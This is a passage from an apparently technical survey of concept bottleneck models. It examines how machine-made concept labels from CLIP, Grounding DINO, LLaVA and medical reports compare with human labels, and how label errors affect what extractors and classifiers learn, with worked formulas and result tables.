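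This is good evidence that the names usually describe something real. The comparison with human names is less impressive than it looks, because the people who wrote those names had only the word list, while the language model saw 50 to 100 tags. The study also doesn't test whether a given passage has the right labels.

### Training a language model on the labels

Guide Labs used Atlas to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it released in February 2026. Before the model predicts a word, it rewrites its internal features $h$ as a sum of three parts:

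$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers the labelled concepts. Each $k_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is a learned vector for that concept. The second sum covers a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels or names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. The unlabelled concepts are necessary because no list of concepts contains everything a model needs to write a sentence.

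The labels belong to whole passages, but the model estimates concepts at every token. If a passage has the label "ice cream", most of its words may be about something else. Steerling-8B combines the token estimates with a logical "or", so the passage has the concept if at least one token does. A common formula is one minus the product of $(1 - k)$ over all tokens, where $k$ is a token's estimate for the concept. For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84. The second token contributes most to this result, so the model can learn where a concept occurs without anyone marking the place. As in Atlas, labels record only which concepts are present, and an unmarked concept counts as unknown.

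According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also reports that in a series of smaller training runs, the larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

### Does the model use its concepts?

A model can learn to match concept labels without using those concepts to produce its output. Guide Labs itself raises this objection against probes, which are classifiers fitted to a trained network's features. A probe may accurately detect "football" in features that the network doesn't use to predict the next word.

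A version of CB-LLM that generates text had this problem inside its bottleneck. Sun and colleagues used the datasets' classes as its concepts and added a second set of features without labels. On DBpedia, the concept values identified a text's class with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers set a concept to a high value and had the model write, only 21% of the texts belonged to the chosen class, because the model relied mostly on the unlabelled features. Training those features to contain no information about the concepts raised the figure to 76%.

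Guide Labs replies that in Steerling-8B, the concepts are part of the calculation. The score of a possible next word $y$ is $\bar h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is the vector for that word, so concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i K_i \cdot W_y$. If the concept "football" has a probability of 0.9 and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "goalkeeper" is 2.0, the concept adds 1.8 to that word's score. If the dot product is close to zero, the concept has almost no effect, however accurately the model detects it, and a user can see this. Guide Labs also randomly drops the residual during training so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

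This answers the objection as far as the size of each contribution goes, but it doesn't show that the contribution comes from what the concept's name means. Guide Labs acknowledges this with the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be calculated correctly, but the name would explain only part of it. The unlabelled concepts can also carry information about football, so removing the labelled one may not remove the topic. The calculation also covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain why the rest of the network gave "football" a probability of 0.9.

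### Labels from medical reports

For many medical images, a specialist has already written a report describing what they show. Extracting labels from these reports costs much less than asking a specialist to look at every image again. It also differs from how MONET learned from articles and textbooks, because each report describes a particular patient's images.

SKET, the Semantic Knowledge Extractor Tool, does this for pathology reports, which describe tissue samples. It uses hand-written rules and pretrained language models to find medical terms in a report and link them to a fixed list of concepts. It needs no labelled reports for training, and its developers tested it on 3,769 reports. The extracted concepts can serve as labels for images of the same samples. However, many of them are diagnoses, such as a type of cancer. These are useful for training an ordinary classifier, but a CBM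 would have to predict the diagnosis from concepts that are evidence for it.

In 2023, Alukaev and colleagues proposed cross-modal conceptualization, which doesn't start from a list of concepts. One network is given an x-ray and another its report, and both are trained to predict the same set of present/absent concepts. Training favours concepts that help predict the diagnosis and that both networks can detect. After training, the model needs only the image.

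Something can become a concept only if the reports contain information about it. A hospital's marker in the corner of an x-ray might help predict the diagnosis, but radiologists don't write about it, so the text network can't recognise it. Alukaev and colleagues found that using reports made models less dependent on such shortcuts. A model can still learn a shortcut if the reports contain traces of it. For example, very ill patients often have their x-rays taken in bed, and the report may mention this. The concepts also have no names at first, so someone has to use the words in the reports to work out what each one means.

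Both approaches can only learn from what doctors write down, and doctors write reports to answer a clinical question, not to describe everything visible. A radiologist may write "no pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) if the referring doctor asked about it, but otherwise leave it out. The written statement gives a reliable "absent" label, but an omission should count as unknown. Phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia" fit neither label.

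Reports often leave out the features a CBM needs most. A pathologist may write only the name of a tumour, because another doctor doesn't need to know which cell shapes led to that conclusion. If a language model fills in the typical cell shapes from the diagnosis, the concept labels again depend on the answer the CBM is meant to predict, as in CB-LLM.

Some reports also include information that the image doesn't show. Judging a finding "unchanged since March" requires the earlier image, and a mention of smoking may come from the patient's history. An extractor trained to predict such labels from the image alone can only guess or learn to use other image features that happen to correlate with them.

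## How well machine-made labels agree with human ones

We can measure how good machine-made labels are by having a model label a dataset that people have already labelled, then comparing the two sets of labels. Debole and colleagues did this for three labelling models and three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, published as a journal article in 2026. They also trained CBMs on the machine-made labels and compared the CBMs' concept values with the human labels.

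Every method used the concept names that came with each dataset, lightly reworded, rather than names written by a language model. Each machine-made label therefore corresponds to exactly one human label.

### Precision and recall

CUB supplied 112 concepts. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, supplied 39, such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair", and the task is to predict the person's gender. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of one coloured object in a coloured room. It has 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether the object is red and pill-shaped.

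The labelling models were CLIP, Grounding DINO (the detector used in VLG-CBM) and LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model. CLIP returns scores, so the researchers chose a cut-off for each concept by fitting it to some of the human labels. Someone without human labels couldn't do this, so the figures somewhat overstate how well CLIP would work for them. If LLaVA still didn't answer yes or no after a reminder, the researchers recorded the concept as absent.

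| Labelling model | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Marking Shapes3d concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.12, because each picture has five of the 42 concepts: one of ten floor colours, one of ten wall colours, one of ten object colours, one of eight sizes and one of four shapes. LLaVA's precision was no better than that. Grounding DINO's was slightly better, and its recall came from marking a great many concepts as present.

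Guessing would probably score about 0.5 on CelebA and CUB, because Debole and colleagues report "macro" averages, which normally give present and absent labels equal weight within each concept. If so, Grounding DINO on CelebA and CLIP on CUB barely beat guessing. But the researchers don't explain how they calculated the averages, and the very low scores on Shapes3d suggest that they did it differently there.

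They offer two explanations for the differences between datasets. A concept may not have appeared under that name in the model's training data, or the images may look unlike its training images. For Shapes3d they favour the second, because training data drawn from a large part of the internet surely includes colours and simple shapes.

Their analysis of the CBMs trained on CLIP's scores found that the value for "green object" also responded to green and lime floors, walls and objects. CLIP apparently detects that something is green but not which thing. Some of the concept names would be hard for a person to apply too. The eight sizes include "slightly big", "big" and "very big", and nobody could choose between these from a single picture without seeing the others.

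### Did the labelling models know the class?

The high scores on CUB are harder to interpret than the low ones elsewhere. According to the appendix to the 2025 preprint, the prompt that Debole and colleagues used for LLaVA gives the true class of the image before asking whether the concept is present. In the version of CUB used here, all birds of a species have the same human labels. A chat model given the name "American goldfinch" could therefore answer many of the questions using information about goldfinches from its training, without using the photograph.

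Grounding DINO may have had an even greater advantage. Srivastava and colleagues used the same detector on the same bird photographs and measured a precision of about 0.72, far below the 0.97 in the table. Different averaging could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Debole and colleagues don't state which concepts they gave the detector. Their code page lists the original VLG-CBM code among its resources, and VLG-CBM gives the detector only the concepts on the true class's list. If those lists came from CUB's human labels, false positives would be almost impossible, because the human labels mark every concept on a species' list as present in every photograph of that species.

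This would explain the pattern in the table better than familiarity does, since it is hard to see why a detector would find a buff under-tail on a bird more reliably than a hat on a celebrity. But it remains a conjecture, and the evidence for it, a hint in a list of resources, is weak. Running the detector again with all 112 concepts for every photograph would settle the question. Until someone does that, 0.97 is not a safe estimate of how well a detector labels birds without being given their species.

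### How the trained models compare

Debole and colleagues trained LaBo and label-free CBM with CLIP, VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO, and a plain CBM on LLaVA's answers. They compared these models with a standard CBM trained on the human labels.

The journal article reports a concept AUC of 0.25 on CUB for both LaBo and label-free CBM. Taken literally, this would mean that images without a concept usually score higher than images with it. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.45 for the same two methods. The models seem to be the same, since their task and disentanglement scores match the earlier ones to within 0.03 on all three datasets. The measure probably changed, because the earlier figures look like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores the share of positive labels (20% on CUB) instead of 0.5. The researchers don't comment on the change.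 The table below uses the later figures for concept AUC, which don't include the model trained on LLaVA's labels, and the journal article's figures for everything else.

Two of its columns need explaining. Leakage, as Debole and colleagues measure it, asks whether the model's concept values predict the answer better than the human labels do. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one classifier on the model's values for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the human labels for the same concepts. If $F_\ell$ and $F^*_\ell$ are the F1 scores of the two classifiers, then

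$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_\ell \max(F_\ell - F^*_\ell,\, 0)}{\sum_\ell (1 - F^*_\ell)}.$$

Suppose human labels for three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's values give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85. The gains are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, since the drop on the third concept counts as 0. They total 0.4 out of a possible 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so leakage is 0.4. In a check with artificial data, leakage was 0.02 for random concept values and between 0.58 and 0.96 for values made by adding noise to the answer.

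Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept carries information about only one human concept. A random forest predicts every human label from the learned values. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of learned concept $i$'s total importance that goes to human concept $j$, the score of concept $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}.$$

The score is 1 if the learned concept matters for only one human concept. With four human concepts, it is 0.5 if the learned concept matters equally for two of them.

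| Dataset | Model (source of labels) | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Standard CBM (human) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| | Plain CBM (LLaVA) | 0.54 | | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM (human) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
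| | LaBo (CLIP) | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| | Plain CBM (LLaVA) | 0.95 | | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CUB | Standard CBM (human) | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo (CLIP) | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
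| | Plain CBM (LLaVA) | 0.66 | | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Concepts learned from machine-made labels match the human labels much less well than the standard CBM's concepts do, except for VLG-CBM on CUB, whose labels may have benefited from the true class. On the same dataset, Label-free CBM's concept values rank photographs slightly worse than chance, yet the model identifies species about as well as the standard CBM.

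Debole and colleagues report lower task scores on CUB than the methods' original papers do. They attribute this to their shorter vocabulary, since the original models used between 370 and several thousand concepts for the same birds. LaBo was also the only method without a backbone pretrained on CUB.

Disentanglement follows the same pattern as concept AUC. For instance, the LLaVA-trained model's value for "wearing lipstick" also carried information about arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Some of these features do occur together, so the researchers added a fourth measure, impurity, which penalises only relations that differ from those among the human labels. On this measure, where zero is best, the standard CBM scored 0.08 to 0.13 and the others 0.10 to 0.20.

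Leakage shows a different pattern, and a low value isn't always a good sign. On Shapes3d, VLG-CBM hardly leaks because its concept values carry little information about the answer. On CUB, the human labels are identical for all birds of a species, so together they already carry much of the information about the species and leave little for a model to add. The measure is most informative on CelebA, where the human concepts don't fully determine gender and even the standard CBM leaks.

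The model trained on LLaVA's labels leaks most on CelebA, at 0.99. The prompt may be the cause. If it told LLaVA the person's gender before asking about lipstick or a necktie, the labels would pass information about gender to the model. Debole and colleagues don't discuss this, and the same prompt produced little leakage on Shapes3d, so other causes are possible.

The paper's abstract concludes that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Across the 75 trained models, however, concept AUC had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. That conclusion fits only leakage, the one measure that concept AUC did not track.

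### Values that look like probabilities

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues also tested calibration, which means that a concept should be present in about 80% of the cases where its predicted value is 0.8. They sorted the predictions by value, added up the differences between true labels and predictions, and reported how far the running average strayed, with zero meaning perfect calibration.

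LaBo's errors were 0.89 on Shapes3d, 0.77 on CelebA and 0.80 on CUB. These are close to the shares of concepts that are absent (86%, 78% and 80%), which is the error we would expect from a model that gives every concept a value near 1. Read as a probability, such a value means the concept is almost certainly present. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM did better, with errors between 0.21 and 0.42. The standard CBM, which is trained on human labels, had errors between 0.32 and 0.38, so human labels alone don't make concept values reliable as probabilities.

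The same paper adds a medical dataset, Derma, with about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The standard CBM reached a concept AUC of 0.91, LaBo 0.57, label-free CBM 0.56 and VLG-CBM 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But Derma's seven concepts are types of lesion, and the task is to tell malignant from benign. The test therefore shows that general-purpose models can't recognize a type of skin lesion from its name. They might do better with visible signs such as an irregular border.

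### Errors in the human labels

All these figures treat the human labels as correct. This is safe for Shapes3d, where the labels came from the program that drew the pictures, not from people. For the other datasets it is an assumption, and Debole and colleagues don't measure how often the human labels are wrong.

Koh and colleagues cleaned CUB by giving every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote over that species' photographs. This corrects the crowd workers' careless answers but creates new errors. If most goldfinch photographs had the label "black forehead", it was also given to females, which don't have one, and to birds photographed from behind.

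Suppose a feature is visible in 20 of a species' 30 photographs. After the vote, all 30 have the label "present". A model that labels the feature only where it is visible agrees with 20 of them, for a recall of 67%. A model that identifies the species and labels each photograph from its field-guide description agrees with all 30. The cleaned labels therefore favour models that infer features from the species over models that label what is visible, and some of the concepts LLaVA "missed" on CUB may be correct answers.

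The standard CBM's concept AUC of 0.97 on CUB has the same weakness, since the only inputs to its concept layer are the 200 outputs of a network pretrained on CUB, one for each species. With the original labels for individual photographs, Saralajew and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.64. Part of that difference must come from careless answers, and part from the fact that the labels for a single photograph aren't fully determined by the species.

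Another problem with CelebA is that two careful people can disagree about some of its concepts, such as "attractive", "big nose", "young" and "oval face". The standard CBM's concept F1 was 0.77 on CelebA, compared with 0.99 on Shapes3d, probably in part because CelebA's labels are inconsistent. But inconsistent labels can't be the main reason for CLIP's poor results. The standard CBM ranked CelebA's images with an AUC of 0.93, so the labels contain many consistent patterns that the CLIP-based models, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, failed to recover. Some of those patterns may be the annotators' habits, such as calling mostly young people attractive, which a model can learn only from their labels.

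Even a small error rate in the human labels can substantially lower a model's measured recall. Suppose a concept is present in 20% of images, and people label 5% of images wrongly, whether or not the concept is there. They correctly mark 19% of all images as "present" and wrongly mark another 4%. A perfect labelling model would agree with the 19% and appear to miss the 4%, so its measured recall would be 19/23, or 83%. Its measured precision would be 95%. If the concept were present in only 5% of images, the same error rate would reduce a perfect model's measured recall to 50%.

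These comparisons lack a measure of how well two people agree when they label the same images independently. LLaVA's precision of 0.69 against CelebA's labels would be impressive if a second human annotator reached 0.75, but poor if that annotator reached 0.95. This measure is most needed in medicine, where specialists can disagree and Derma's single label per image doesn't show whether they did. An easier check is to show a sample of the disagreements between machine and human labels to someone who doesn't know which label came from a person.

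### Would newer models do better?

CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA-Phi3 was small even by 2024 standards, so these results are weak evidence about the best labelling models available at the end of 2026. A leading chat model from 2026 could almost certainly distinguish a green cube from a green wall. Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might label better, but explain that builders of CBMs rarely use them because they need more computing power. In Shi and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o, now an old model, was already far better than a detector at judging actions and relations.

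Evidence from image classification, a related task, suggests that agreement between machine-made and human concept labels needs to be measured carefully. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) examines why studies disagree about how well chat models classify images, and traces the conflict to test protocols that inflate or understate their performance. Multiple-choice questions with implausible wrong options inflate the scores. Other studies discarded answers that were not on the list of classes. The order of the images and the number processed together also affected accuracy substantially. The quality of the reference labels mattered too, and the researchers relabelled 625 of ImageNet's classes, allowing several labels per image.

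Similar mistakes are easy to make when testing concept labels. Stronger models have learned more about birds, so their agreement with CUB's species-wide labels would rise even if their answers relied no more on what each photograph shows, particularly when the prompt names the species. A convincing test would withhold the species from the model, cover every concept, and include enough photographs in which the bird's usual features are hidden or missing.

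## How label errors change what the model learns

Comparing machine-made labels with human ones shows how many are wrong, but not how those errors affect what a model learns. At the same error rate, random mistakes can do little harm and consistent ones a great deal.

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when each of these happens in CBMs that keep the backbone fixed and train only a linear concept extractor on its features, as post-hoc CBM and label-free CBM do.

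### What makes an extractor faithful

They call an extractor faithful if no other weights would predict the true concepts better on the images where the model will be used. Let $f(x)$ be the backbone's features for image $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ the extractor with weights $\theta$. The faithful extractor has the weights that minimise

$$J_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c)\big],$$

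where $L$ is the concept loss and the average covers the target images and their true concept labels $c$.

Under this definition, a faithful extractor is the best one that the backbone allows, so it can still be bad at detecting wing colour if the features don't represent it. The definition also allows some shortcuts. If every bird with black wings in the target images also has a yellow back, an extractor that responds to yellow backs can reach the minimum, even though a person reading "black wings" in an explanation would expect it to respond to the wings.

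### Concepts learned on other images

A post-hoc CBM learns its concepts from a borrowed dataset, so it minimises the error there, $J_{\text{source}}$, instead of $J_{\text{task}}$. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation to limit the difference:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d$ measures how much the backbone's features differ between the two sets of images. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single extractor can achieve on both datasets. This bound limits the error in the concepts themselves, unlike Xu and colleagues' bound.

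To estimate $d$, we can train a linear classifier to tell from the backbone's features which dataset an image came from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. Random guessing gives an error rate of 0.5, so $d = 0$. An error rate of 0.1 gives $d = 1.6$, which adds 0.8 to the bound. Since the average error can't exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative once the datasets are easy to tell apart. But estimating $d$ requires no concept labels for the target images, so it could help someone choose between several borrowed datasets.

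Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because a concept should mean the same thing in both datasets. But even when it does, a single linear extractor may not work well on both kinds of image.

In their tests, the estimated divergence correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error across four kinds of computer-drawn image, and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden. The CUB result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, partly because the test matched CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which don't mean the same thing. The test also took the examples with a concept from one dataset and those without it from the other. An extractor could separate these examples by recognising which dataset they came from, which is easiest when the datasets look different and the divergence is high. The design may therefore have produced part of the correlation.

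### Why random errors can cancel

Machine-made labels for the target images avoid the problem of different images, but some of the labels are wrong. To see what this does, take one present/absent concept and let $p(x)$ be the extractor's predicted probability. With true labels $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shows how the loss changes with the weights, is $\mathbb{E}[(p - c)f]$. Training on machine-made labels $\tilde c$ stops where $\mathbb{E}[(p - \tilde c)f] = 0$. At that point, the gradient of the true loss is

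$$\mathbb{E}[(p - c)f] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p - \tilde c)f]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}[(\tilde c - c)f] = \mathbb{E}[(\tilde c - c)f].$$

If the result is zero, the extractor is also the best one for the true labels, because this loss has no other local minima. So wrong labels do no harm if the errors, $\tilde c - c$, are unrelated to every feature. The same argument works for squared error but doesn't strictly cover the cubed similarity that label-free CBM uses.

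Suppose a labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water. One backbone feature is 1 when a hull is visible, and another is 1 when water is visible. The table compares the 20 mistakes this rule makes in 100 photographs with 20 mistakes spread evenly over all kinds of photograph. A false "boat" label counts as +1 and a false "no boat" label as −1.

| Photographs | Number | Errors if water means "boat" | Random errors |
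|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 15 | 0 | −3 |
| Boat on land | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| Water without a boat | 15 | +15 | +3 |
| Neither | 65 | 0 | +13 |
| **Total where water is visible** | 30 | **+15** | **0** |
| **Total where a hull is visible** | 20 | **−5** | **−4** |

Dividing the two totals by 100 gives $\mathbb{E}[(\tilde c - c)f]$ for each feature. With the water rule, the total for water is positive, so the extractor gives water too much weight, and the total for hulls is negative, so it gives hulls too little. The extractor can match every label using only water. It then marks 30 photographs as boats, half of them wrongly, and misses the five boats on land. More photographs labelled in the same way wouldn't correct these errors.

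With random errors, the mistakes on photographs of water cancel out, so using water doesn't help the extractor predict the labels. The mistakes on hulls don't cancel out, because errors can only lower the label of a boat and raise the label of anything else. Random flips therefore don't quite meet the condition, although Schmalwasser and colleagues use them as their example of harmless errors. The damage is mild, though. The extractor learns a probability of 0.8 for photographs with a hull and 0.2 for the others, instead of 1 and 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies every photograph correctly.

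### Experiments with drawn shapes

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on Elements, the set of computer-drawn images from *Explaining Explainability*, where the true concepts are known. Each target image shows one object with one of three colours, four shapes and three textures, which makes ten concepts and 36 possible classes. Every object has three of the ten concepts, so a model that always answered "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 70%.

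They measured task accuracy both with a final classifier trained on the extractor's outputs as usual and with a fixed classifier that applied the true rule for turning concepts into classes. The alignment column gives the cosine similarity between the extractor's weights for a concept and a reference direction learned from true labels.

| What the extractor learned from | Concept accuracy on target | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, true rule | Alignment |
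|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Dissimilar images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
| Target images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Target images, CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
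| Target images, labels from DINOv3 (a newer image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Target images, Grounding DINO's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row because it can adapt to whatever the extractor produces. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random projections can support high accuracy. The true rule is fixed, and it gave the right class only 21% of the time when applied to the output of the extractor trained on dissimilar images. That extractor's concept accuracy fell from 98% on those images to 77% on the target.

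The extractor trained on randomly flipped labels agreed with 75% of them. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so that is the highest agreement possible without reproducing any of the flips. The extractor trained on CLIP's labels agreed with 79% of them but with only 56% of the true ones, because it had learned to reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

The true rule can be accurate even when concept accuracy is low. Training on images in which every object has the concept gave a concept accuracy of only 70%, but the true rule was 99% accurate. A shifted cut-off would explain this. An image with one red object probably gets a lower "red" score than an image with several, so the score falls below the cut-off but is still higher than the scores for "green" and "blue". If the rule compares scores within each group, it can still find the class.

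With Grounding DINO, the pattern is reversed. Its concept accuracy is 85%, but that still means an average of 1.5 wrong concepts per image, and the rule needs the colour, the shape and the texture. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that the detector struggled to find most concepts in these drawings, so many of its correct answers were presumably "absent". The resulting class accuracy of 4% is hardly better than the 2.8% expected from guessing among 36 classes.

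### What correlation and alignment miss

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure how systematic a labeller's errors are by correlating them with each of the backbone's features and averaging the absolute correlations. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, so they conclude that Grounding DINO is the best choice by this criterion. Under the true rule, however, Grounding DINO had the lowest accuracy, at 4%, compared with 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

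The differences in correlation are tiny, and an average correlation doesn't show how many labels are wrong or whether the features involved matter for the concept. The models also differ in more than their labels, because the Grounding DINO model used VLG-CBM's training procedure and the other two used label-free CBM's. The Grounding DINO model had the highest concept accuracy of the three, so the ranking agrees with one of the measures, but the ranking is a poor guide to whether the concepts can support the right answer. Calculating it also requires true concept labels, which most users don't have.

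On 50 CUB concepts, the errors of all three machine labellers correlated significantly with the backbone's features, while errors introduced by randomly flipping 40% of the labels did not. This suggests that machine-made labels have systematic errors on real photographs too, though the test treats every disagreement with CUB's human labels as a machine error.

Low alignment alone is weak evidence that a concept is wrong. The extractor trained on random flips gets about 98% of the concepts right, although its alignment of 0.02 would normally mean that it had learned an unrelated direction. As with the concept vectors from ADE20k and Pascal, two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still sort the images alike. The scores also seem to depend on the training procedure. All four extractors trained with the label-free CBM or VLG-CBM procedure score 0.05 or less, and all four post-hoc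 ones score at least 0.47, including the one trained on abstract patterns.

### Random errors that do harm

The claim that random errors are nearly harmless seems to conflict with the results in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label in CUB and AwA2 with a fixed probability between 10% and 40%, then fine-tuned a whole image network on the corrupted data. In their main experiments, they trained the extractor and a linear final classifier independently. They also corrupted the class labels, but wrong concept labels alone caused almost all the damage.

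With clean CUB labels, concept accuracy was 96.5% and task accuracy was 74.3%. The table shows the results with noisy labels for the three ways of training a CBM. Independent and sequential training use the same extractor, so they have the same concept accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Concept accuracy, joint | Task accuracy, joint |
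|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

AwA2, which has 50 animal classes and far more images, was less affected. With independent training, flipping 30% of its labels lowered task accuracy from 86.5% to 77.1%, but flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%.

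Joint training kept task accuracy much higher, but its concept predictions matched the true labels less well. Its concept accuracy was always close to the share of labels that remained correct (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). This could happen if the model had learned to imitate the noise, or if a good model were scored against test labels with the same noise. In the second case, the figures would exaggerate the damage to its concepts.

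The harm was also uneven across concepts. For a typical species, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, Park and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. They suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly the features the species has. About 20% of CUB's labels are "present", and an extractor that tends to predict "absent" when its confidence is low would get exactly those labels wrong. This would also explain why, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all vulnerable.

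### Why the two studies differ

The results for concept accuracy conflict less than those for task accuracy. With 20% of CUB's labels flipped, Park and colleagues' extractor still got 91.6% of the concepts right, so many of the errors averaged out. This is less impressive than the 98% on Elements, because always answering "absent" on CUB would give about 80%.

Three differences in design probably explain most of the gap. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear layer on a fixed backbone, which has limited capacity to memorise individual wrong labels, whereas Park and colleagues let the whole network adapt to them. Elements also has easier concepts, ten simple properties that the backbone had already learned to recognise, while CUB has 112 details of real birds. Finally, CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species over which to average out label errors.

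Label errors also affect the final classifier, which in independent training learns directly from the flipped labels. If 30% of labels are flipped, a concept present in 20% of photographs is labeled as present in 38% of them, so the classifier learns from inputs that look quite different from the extractor's outputs. Sequential training removes this mismatch, and at that noise level it raised task accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0%. In the test with the true rule on Elements, the classifier never learned from a wrong label.

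Interventions help separate damage to the extractor from damage to the classifier. When Park and colleagues replaced every concept value with the true one, accuracy was 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels, 89.4% with 30% of labels flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped. The classifier therefore still worked well at 30% when it received correct concepts, but at 40% it was unreliable even with them.

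Park and colleagues also tried more structured errors, such as flipping neighbouring concepts together or mixing up labels within a group like wing colours. The results were broadly similar to those with independent flips, with slightly larger losses in concept accuracy at high noise levels. However, they still added these errors at random, regardless of what each photograph showed, so the experiments don't test the kind of mistake that turns "boat" into "water".

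### Consistent errors and task accuracy

Park and colleagues also tested consistent errors by having ChatGPT label each bird species with CUB's concepts and training a CBM on the result. These labels had a similarity of 21.8% to the human ones. Marking every concept absent would match the human labels far more often than that, so the figure probably measures the overlap among concepts marked present. Even so, task accuracy was 68.5%, 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

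Every photograph of a species received the same labels, so a wrong list of features can still identify a goldfinch if it differs from the lists for other birds. Consistent errors can therefore give the concepts the wrong meaning while barely reducing task accuracy, whereas random errors can reduce accuracy while leaving the meanings mostly correct.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that interventions, which correct a model's concept values, can lower accuracy when the concept labels come from CLIP. Their models sorted drawings of fictional robots into two types, using 12 concepts such as "has knees" and "has antennae". Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the true concept labels from 77.6% to 85.7%. It lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM, which used CLIP's labels for the same concepts, from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. Accuracy fell by a similar amount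 when they only rounded the label-free model's own concept values to 0 or 1. The model had apparently relied on information in the exact values, which any correction removes.

The distribution of a corrector's errors across concepts also matters. In the same task, a language model and a simulated expert were each correct on 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement of perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only their answers about knees, the improvements were swapped too.

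## Why task accuracy does not show that the concepts are right

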